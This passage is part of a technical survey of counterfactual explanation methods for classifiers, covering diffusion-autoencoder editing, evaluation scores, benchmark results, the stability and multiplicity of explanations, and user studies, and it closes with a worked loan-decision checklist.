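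1. Encode the image as z and read off its coefficient c for a direction v.
2. Find the noise from which the diffusion model would redraw the query exactly.
3. Replace c with the largest or smallest value c′ seen in validation data, which gives z′ = z + (c′ − c)v.
4. Decode z′ with the stored noise and run the classifier on the result.

The stored noise keeps the pose, layout and texture that the code doesn't describe, much as adding back the residual does for an ordinary autoencoder. To choose between the largest and smallest value, DiDAE fits a linear approximation of the classifier, P(z) = w·z + b. A step of length

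δ = −P(z)/(w·v)

would reach the boundary of this approximation. If P(z) is −1.2 and w·v is 0.4, δ is 3. With a coefficient of 0.5 and a largest observed value of 4.1, DiDAE moves by 3.6, and the approximate score becomes −1.2 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 0.24. It always goes to the end of the observed range, so it usually changes the direction by more than necessary.

A counterfactual takes one edit and one decoding, because no step needs a gradient or repeated attempts. The table compares DiDAE with SCE on one graphics processor. As before, "errors removed" is measured on the classifier after retraining.

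| Images | DiDAE, per second | SCE, per second | DiDAE, errors removed | SCE, errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares | 47.8 | 0.02 | 77% | 91% |
| Blond hair | 14.3 | 0.02 | 36% | 23% |
| Tissue samples | 0.35 | 0.02 | 35% | 22% |

DiDAE is about 2,400 times as fast as SCE on the squares but only 17 times as fast on tissue samples. These times exclude training the decoder and dictionary, which users can skip for natural photographs because ready-made ones exist. An older diffusion autoencoder without gradients was even faster than DiDAE, but it offers only one direction per classifier and flipped no decisions on the squares. DiDAE's advantage in repair is clear for hair colour, but on tissue samples its result varied by about 10 points between runs. SCE was so slow that Bender and colleagues ran it only once on each of the two real datasets.

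### Train tracks and water jets

The same procedure can be run over a whole dataset to look for shortcuts that nobody suspected. Bender and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary photographs. They fitted the linear approximation using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions, with a penalty that leaves only a few of them in use. They then ranked these few by verified flips. A flip counts as verified if the real classifier changes its decision about the decoded image and a check with the foundation model shows that the intended coefficient has moved.

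A direction that changes the body of the car ranked first, as it should. Train tracks ranked second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. Earlier research had already reported graffiti as a misleading cue for freight cars, but not tracks. The counterfactuals also showed that the direction a program had labelled "tracks" is more specifically a view down the middle of a receding track. Many of the edited pictures contain no car, and the classifier still classifies the empty track as a freight car.

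One of the researchers marked the direction as a shortcut, and the classifier was then retrained once. Its accuracy, averaged over both types of car with and without tracks, rose from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. This is weak evidence that the retraining worked, because the original classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. The counterfactuals are better evidence that the shortcut exists.

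In a second test, the correlation to be found was known in advance. Bender and colleagues selected training photographs so that a jet of water correlated with fireboats, and DiDAE ranked the water jet first. After retraining, accuracy on boats without a jet rose from 93.4 to 98.1 per cent. Each edit has to be decoded because many of the flips predicted by the linear approximation fail verification. It predicted 444 flips for the water jet, of which 92 passed, and 309 for a direction labelled "hertfordshire", of which four passed.

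After finding a shortcut, one can delete its direction from the codes or retrain with counterfactuals. In the hair-colour task, for classifiers built directly on the foundation model, deletion removed 23 per cent of the errors and retraining removed 71 per cent. Bender and colleagues explain that a foundation model spreads a concept over many directions, so deleting one leaves most of the others in place.

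DiDAE is limited by the directions in its dictionary and the changes its decoder can render. Some directions have no recognisable meaning, and verification confirms only that the number changed. Far fewer of the predicted flips remain after decoding on varied photographs than on faces, and an edit along the tracks direction often changes the whole scene instead of just adding rails. Bender and colleagues suspect that the real photographs fall into separate regions and the decoder has to jump between them, but they haven't tested this.

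## Measuring quality, stability and usefulness to people

Nearly every comparison described so far used its own set of scores, so the results are hard to compare. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on automatic scores for explanations and sorted the scores into 41 groups. They found no consensus on which scores to use. An earlier review they cite lists 66 for counterfactuals alone.

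Anyone who has to judge a finished method can still follow a fixed procedure:

1. Before training anything, set aside queries for the test and a separate batch of records for the model that will score plausibility.
2. Run the method on every test query without changing its settings, and count the failures. Run two simple methods on the same queries, such as plain gradient search and the nearest accepted record.
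3. Round the counts, restore the immutable features and run each result through the original classifier.
4. Compare closeness and plausibility on the queries that every method solved.
5. Repeat the search from slightly altered queries, and try the counterfactuals on retrained classifiers.
6. Test whether people who see the counterfactuals understand the classifier better.

The third step matters because rounding can reverse the change in the classifier's decision. The lender who scores income and existing loans would accept an applicant with an income of £43,000 and 1.6 loans, whose score is exactly zero. Rounding to two loans lowers the score to −0.2, and the lender refuses.

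### What the usual scores miss

The flip rate does not measure realism, and an adversarial attack can reach 100 per cent. For images, another useful check is whether the same change also flips the prediction of a second network trained to imitate the classifier.

A low flip rate also distorts the other scores, because they are usually calculated only from the successful counterfactuals. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 methods on three datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, a method that fitted a linear approximation to a neural network and passed it to an integer program reversed only 7 per cent of the unfavourable decisions. Its plausibility score was 0.89 out of 1, against 0.58 for Wachter and colleagues' search, which reversed all of them. The higher score covers only a small and probably easy part of the test set.

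For an input with d features, the two standard measures of change are

share of features changed = (number of features where x′ differs from x0) / d

average change = (|x′₁ − x0,₁| + … + |x′_d − x0,_d|) / d

Adversarial examples score well on the average change. Latent methods score poorly on the share of features changed, because a decoder rarely reproduces any value exactly. A threshold like the one in *GradCFA* keeps negligible differences from being counted as changes.

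Pawelczyk and colleagues also count redundant changes. They reset one changed feature at a time to its original value and count the resets that leave the new decision in place. This is useful for the lender who computes 3x1 − x2 − 2 from two credit ratings. Suppose a latent search moves an applicant from (0, 0) to (1.05, 1.05), where the score is 0.10. Resetting the second rating to 0 raises the score to 1.15, so that change was redundant and even counted against the applicant. This one extra call to the classifier reveals the second rating's negative weight, which was obscured when both ratings rose together.

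The count can also overstate how many changes an applicant could leave out. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a guarantor or a high income, and the counterfactual adds both. Each change counts as redundant because the other is enough, but the applicant still needs one of them.

Laugel and colleagues measure plausibility with a neighbour ratio, which is high for counterfactuals far from real records. The share of counterfactuals above a cut-off is more informative than the mean ratio, which can obscure a few absurd results. In their iris example, one method had a ratio between 0 and 3 for 86.7 per cent of the test flowers and about 14 for some of the others.

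Another common score looks at the neighbours' classes:

neighbour agreement = share of the five nearest records that the classifier puts in the target class

A value near 1 means that nearly all the records closest to the counterfactual belong to accepted applicants, but the score doesn't measure how far away those records are. An applicant with ratings of (100, 100) would score 1, because the five nearest records, however distant, all belong to accepted applicants.

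IM1 compares two autoencoders, one trained only on the target class and one trained only on the original class:

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_target(x′)‖² / ‖x′ − AE_original(x′)‖²

Suppose a search turns a five into a three. The autoencoder for threes rebuilds the result with a squared error of 12, and the one for fives with an error of 16. IM1 is 12/16 = 0.75, and values below 1 mean that the image looks more like a three than a five. A scribble with errors of 90 and 120 would also score 0.75, although neither autoencoder can rebuild it well, so the two errors should appear next to the ratio. IM1 can also be almost the same for sets of images that look very different. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022), it was 0.98 for digits that people had edited by hand and 1.01 for digits produced by a plain gradient search.

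IM2, which Van Looveren and Klaise proposed together with IM1, compares the target-class autoencoder with one trained on all classes:

IM2 = ‖AE_target(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖² / ‖x′‖₁

A low IM2 means the two autoencoders rebuild the counterfactual in the same way. The denominator is the total brightness of the image, so thicker strokes can improve the score. For example, a squared difference of 6 gives an IM2 of 0.06 when the total brightness is 100 and 0.04 when it is 150.

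### Is the counterfactual connected to real cases?

A classifier can assign small regions to the target class even though they contain no training records. A counterfactual from such a region is valid and may be close to real data, but it reflects an accident of training. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training record of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. For a physician, they argue, an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases would be useless or even dangerous.

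No program can check every point on every path, so their test uses chains of short steps:

1. Find the nearest correctly classified record in another class, and draw a ball around the query that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points in the ball and keep those that the classifier puts in that record's class.
3. Link any two of these points that are less than ε apart, where ε is the largest distance from any sampled point to its nearest neighbour.
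4. Count a point as justified if a chain of links joins it to the record.
5. For the remaining points, extend the region to the next-nearest record and repeat, until they join a chain or their cluster stops growing.

If ε is too large, the chains jump across boundaries, and if the sample is too small, the test misses pockets.

Laugel and colleagues ran this on five combinations of dataset and classifier. Between 29 and 81 per cent of test queries had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The 81 per cent came from data on reoffending, where on average 27 per cent of the sampled counterfactuals around a person were unjustified. On Boston house prices, the share of queries affected was 63 per cent with a random forest and 29 per cent with a support vector machine, so the choice of classifier made a large difference.

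They then ran three existing methods, including Growing Spheres, on the queries with the most unjustified counterfactuals around them. Of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres, 94 per cent were justified on the reoffending data but only 63 per cent on the iris data. None of the three methods searches a latent space. A decoder would probably keep a search out of pockets far from the data, but not out of pockets on the manifold.

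A counterfactual can pass this test and still be unrealistic. The two-rating lender is linear, so the applicants it would accept form one connected region. The odd counterfactual at (0.6, −0.2) is therefore justified once it is moved slightly past the boundary. A careful evaluation needs both this test, which detects accidental pockets, and the neighbour ratio, which detects points far from the data.

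### Score with a model that did not guide the search

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is a poor measure of realism for counterfactuals that the same autoencoder helped to produce. In the example of the lender with two ratings, the autoencoder replaces both ratings with their average, so it reconstructs every output of its own decoder perfectly. Any counterfactual found by a latent search with this decoder therefore has a reconstruction error of zero, even if it is unrealistic for a particular group.

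Reconstruction error can favor unrealistic counterfactuals, as it does for the lender's newcomers, whose second rating is always half their first. The latent search sends a newcomer at (0.6, 0.3) to (1, 1), which breaks this pattern but has no reconstruction error. The counterfactual (0.8, 0.4) fits the pattern but has a squared error of 0.08, so the autoencoder ranks it lower. A second autoencoder of the same design, trained on the same records, would probably repeat the mistake. A density estimate or the distance to held-out records in the original features would be a better check of realism.

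The same bias affects methods that don't use autoencoders. In their 2026 benchmark, Furman and colleagues measure plausibility with a normalizing flow. PPCEF searches for inputs with a high density under a flow, which partly explains any high score it gets. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of plausibility for PPCEF than for C-CHVAE, which uses a variational autoencoder.

Checking whether a counterfactual reflects what the classifier has learned requires a separate score, even when realism is measured independently. One such score is the counterfactual's distance to samples drawn from the distribution defined by the classifier's own energy function.

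### What the benchmarks found about latent methods

The comparison by Pawelczyk and colleagues included two latent methods. One was REVISE. The other, CLUE, searches the latent space of a VAE for inputs about which the classifier is confident. These are some of the results for the Adult income data, where 24 per cent of people are in the high-income class:

| Method | Flip rate, neural network | Neighbour agreement, neural network | Neighbour agreement, linear classifier | Redundant changes, neural network |
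|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 100% | 0.20 | 0.62 | 8.7 |
| CLUE | 100% | 0.82 | 0.33 | 8.1 |
| FACE | 99% | 0.65 | 0.64 | 5.2 |
| DiCE | 100% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Wachter search | 50% | 0.23 | 0.16 | 4.5 |

The two latent methods swap ranks when the classifier changes, while the result for FACE, which returns real records, hardly changes. Searching a latent space evidently doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual will be among accepted people. Among the methods that take correlations into account, REVISE and CLUE had the smallest total change, by a small margin. They also changed the most features, which Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute to imprecise reconstruction by the decoder.

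Immutable features were another weakness. On Give Me Some Credit, age was the only feature the methods were not supposed to change. REVISE changed it 96 per cent of the time with the linear classifier, because the benchmark's version had no way to hold a feature fixed. FACE did no better. On the Adult data, REVISE took about 8 seconds per person and FACE about 4, although Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the latent methods as the fastest of this group.

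Newer benchmarks give conflicting results for C-CHVAE. Furman and colleagues found that it had near-perfect validity and high density, and that it was the fastest of the methods they compared on classification data, averaging 11.7 seconds. In the RecourseBench tests, however, its counterfactuals were much further from real records than those of plain gradient search. Both benchmarks included the Adult data, but they differed in how they encoded categories, measured plausibility and implemented the methods. Nobody has yet worked out which of these differences explains the conflicting results, so a team considering C-CHVAE should test it on its own data.

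### Small changes to the query

Two applicants with nearly identical files would expect similar explanations. Laugel and colleagues discuss a standard measure of this, where E(x) is the counterfactual for x:

instability at x = largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x_j)‖ / ‖x − x_j‖ over records x_j close to x

For the two-rating lender, the closest counterfactual for the applicant at (0, 0) is (0.6, −0.2), and for the applicant at (0.1, 0.1) it is (0.64, −0.08). The counterfactuals are 0.13 apart and the applicants are 0.14 apart, so the ratio of these distances is 0.89. The latent search returns (1, 1) for both applicants, so its ratio is 0.

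This latent search gets a perfect stability score only because it gives every refused applicant the same answer. Laugel and colleagues point out that a method that always returned the same explanation would be perfectly stable, even if the explanation were wrong. A high ratio is also hard to interpret, since two similar people may be closest to different parts of the boundary. Stability scores are useful as a warning when someone examines the individual cases, but they are a poor target to optimise.

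A model owner can also exploit instability to pass a fairness audit dishonestly. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* shows that the owner can train a network for which the standard searches find equally demanding changes for two groups of people. When the owner secretly makes a small alteration to the favoured group's files before the search starts, the same searches find changes roughly 2 to 20 times smaller for that group. The networks stayed about as accurate as ordinary ones, and the counterfactuals looked no less realistic, so neither accuracy nor plausibility would have alerted the auditor.

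The attack works because a gradient search ends in the local minimum nearest its starting point. The experiments covered plain gradient search, DiCE and the prototype method, but no latent search. A latent gradient search also depends on its starting point, so it may well have the same weakness. An auditor can make the attack harder by adding random noise to the starting point, allowing the search to change fewer features, or requiring a simpler model.

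### Retrained and equally accurate classifiers

An applicant may need a year to act on a counterfactual, and by then the lender may have a new classifier. Even without new data, several classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals. The lender whose score is x1 + x2 − 2 agrees with the first lender about every applicant whose ratings are equal. But it gives the closest counterfactual, (0.6, −0.2), a score of −1.6, so an applicant who reached that point would still be far from getting its loan. Both lenders give the latent counterfactual, (1.05, 1.05), a score of 0.10.

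Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found the same pattern on real data. Counterfactuals from dense regions required larger changes under a single classifier than the closest ones, but remained valid under another classifier more often. The researchers also derived an upper limit on the change needed to satisfy two classifiers at once. This limit depends on how differently the two treat the people they refuse, not directly on their overall error rates. Comparing the accuracy of an old and a new classifier is therefore a poor way to judge whether advice based on the old one still holds.

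They also state that, with a perfect generator, a counterfactual supported by data is less than twice as far from the query as the closest counterfactual. The two-rating lender is a counterexample. Its closest realistic counterfactual, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the query, and its closest counterfactual overall, (0.6, −0.2), is 0.63 away, a ratio of 2.2. The point on the line of equal ratings nearest to (0.6, −0.2) is (0.2, 0.2), which is well within the bound, but the lender refuses it. A realistic counterfactual can therefore be much more than twice as far away as the closest counterfactual when the realistic point nearest to that counterfactual is still on the wrong side of the boundary.

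To run a retraining test, the tester trains, say, 20 classifiers from different random starting weights, keeps those about as accurate as the original, and reports the share that assign each counterfactual to the target class. If the share is low, the usual remedy is to move the counterfactual further into the target class, for example to a later point on LAPACE's path.

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, ask why equally accurate classifiers behave so differently. They take large pretrained networks that turn images or text into codes, leave them unchanged and train a linear classifier on the codes. From each code, a gradient search then tries to flip the decision within a fixed distance and a fixed number of steps. For each query they calculate two quantities:

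boundary distance = |g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖

local support = distance from z to the 20th nearest code of the target class

where g is the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up. For the two-rating lender, g is 2 at (0, 0) and the gradient has a length of √10, so the boundary distance is 0.63. A small value of the second quantity means strong support.

The table compares pairs of pretrained networks with nearly the same accuracy, then linear classifiers retrained on the same codes from different random starting weights. All differences are in percentage points.

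| Data | What differs | Difference in accuracy | Difference in flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pretrained network | 1 | 65 |
| Chest X-rays | Pretrained network | 1 | 27 |
| Film reviews | Pretrained network | 0 | 19 |
| Film reviews (BERT) | Starting weights | 0 | 33 |
| Chest X-rays (ViT) | Starting weights | 0 | 6 |
| Film posters and plots (ViT and RoBERTa) | Starting weights | 2 | 59 |

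The rows for different pretrained networks are harder to interpret because every search on a dataset had the same distance limit, and one network may spread its codes more widely than another. The last three rows avoid this problem because the codes are identical. However, they show the largest gap between any two of the retrained classifiers, so a typical gap is smaller.

Boundary distance predicted the outcome of the search much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the prediction further. Stronger regularisation moved the boundary away from the data and lowered the flip rate, with almost no effect on accuracy. The flip rate therefore depends on the classifier as well as the search method, so methods can be compared fairly only on the same classifier.

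Gemou and colleagues also separate flips that end near target-class examples from those that end where such examples are sparse. They never decode the final codes into images or text, so the results don't show what a person would see. All the classifiers were linear, and a network trained end to end might behave differently.

### What people do when asked for a counterfactual

Few researchers have checked whether their counterfactuals help people. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 7 per cent of the papers on counterfactual methods tested competing methods on users. In their own study, they compared counterfactuals made by people with those generated by four algorithms.

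Researchers trained a network on handwritten digits to an accuracy of 98.9 per cent and picked 50 of the 107 test images it misclassified. Forty-two computer-science students saw each image with its correct and predicted labels, for example a five that the network had labelled as a three. They then edited the image with a simple drawing tool so that the network would label it correctly. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest possible changes. In a smaller pilot, five students edited 30 misclassified sketches of objects such as helicopters and pizzas. For each image, the researchers averaged the students' versions and compared the average with the algorithms' counterfactuals.

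The students changed the digit images much more than plain gradient search, the contrastive method and the prototype method did. Even students who had to change as little as possible changed more than these algorithms did. REVISE changed the images about as much as the students did by one distance measure and more by another.

| Source of the counterfactual | Network's mean confidence, digits | Network's mean confidence, sketches | Usefulness as training examples, digits |
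|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50.1 |
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.34 | 42.7 |
| Contrastive | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43.2 |
| Prototype | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49.3 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.16 | 45.8 |

The researchers measured confidence over many runs of the network, each with random parts switched off. For the last column, they trained a simple classifier on only the 50 counterfactuals and tested it on real digits. The prototype method comes close to people on this measure, but not on confidence.

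REVISE made changes about as large as people did, but the network was least certain about the resulting images. One likely reason is that REVISE stops as soon as the decision flips. It also failed to produce a counterfactual for many of the sketches. Yet its images were the most typical as measured by the local outlier factor, ahead of the students' own. Plausibility scores can therefore give opposite results for the same images.

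People tended to add whole parts. For example, when the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, they drew rotor blades, while the algorithms changed scattered pixels. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people aim for a typical member of the class instead of the nearest point across the boundary. This supports methods that continue past the boundary, at least for correcting misclassified images.

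The study doesn't settle what a counterfactual explanation should look like. The students knew what a five looks like but nothing about how the network worked, so their drawings show what people consider a good five, not what the network responds to. Their task was also to correct a mistake, and someone who asks why a network correctly read a three as a three may want a different kind of change. Nobody in the study had to learn anything from the algorithms' counterfactuals, so it doesn't show which of them are helpful.

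Studies of whether people learn from counterfactuals have mixed results. In the review by Delaney and colleagues, people who saw counterfactuals from a simulated drink-driving app predicted its decisions better than people who saw causal explanations or no explanation. In a study of insulin advice for diabetics, counterfactuals didn't improve people's predictions, and people followed the advice even when it was wrong. In one comparison, people rated a newer method's counterfactuals as more realistic than those from Wachter and colleagues' search. Another comparison found no evidence that people could distinguish counterfactuals computed with a density estimate from those computed without one.

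Asking users whether they like an explanation is not enough to show that it is useful. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely. People also can't tell whether a strange explanation comes from a flaw in the method or in the classifier. A better test is to show counterfactuals to one group but not to another, then ask both to predict the classifier's decisions on new cases. These should include cases the classifier gets wrong, to reveal whether the explanations make people too trusting. Delaney and colleagues estimate that an experiment of this kind with three groups needs more than 100 participants.

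### A checklist for one loan counterfactual

Suppose the two-rating lender wants to send the applicant rated (0, 0) the latent counterfactual (1.05, 1.05). As before, the nearest approved applicants are rated (1.1, 1.1), (1.2, 1.2) and so on, and all have repaid their loans.

| Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the original classifier accept it? | The score is 0.10 | Pass |
| Does reconstruction alone change the decision? | The autoencoder rebuilds (0, 0) exactly | Pass |
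| How much further is it than the closest counterfactual? | 1.48 against 0.63 | Acceptable if the closest one is unrealistic |
| Is every change necessary? | Resetting the second rating raises the score to 1.15 | Fail |
| Is it near real approved applicants? | The neighbour ratio is 0.07/0.14 = 0.5 | Pass |
| Is it connected to a correctly classified case? | Every point between it and (1.1, 1.1) gets approval | Pass |
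| Does a similar applicant get a similar answer? | (0.1, 0.1) gets the same one | Pass, but so does everyone else |
| Does it survive retraining? | A retrained lender with the score 3x1 − x2 − 2.2 gives it −0.10 | Fail |
| Can the applicant act on it? | Only if the same behaviour improves both ratings | Ask the agencies |

The lender can fix the retraining failure by moving the counterfactual to (1.2, 1.2), which scores 0.4 now and 0.2 after retraining. No point on the line of equal ratings can fix the redundant change, because the classifier penalises a higher second rating. In its letter to the applicant, the lender can still offer (1.2, 1.2) as a profile that would get the loan, as long as it doesn't say that the second rating helped. The lender should also give its auditor (0.6, −0.2) and ask why a better rating lowers the score.
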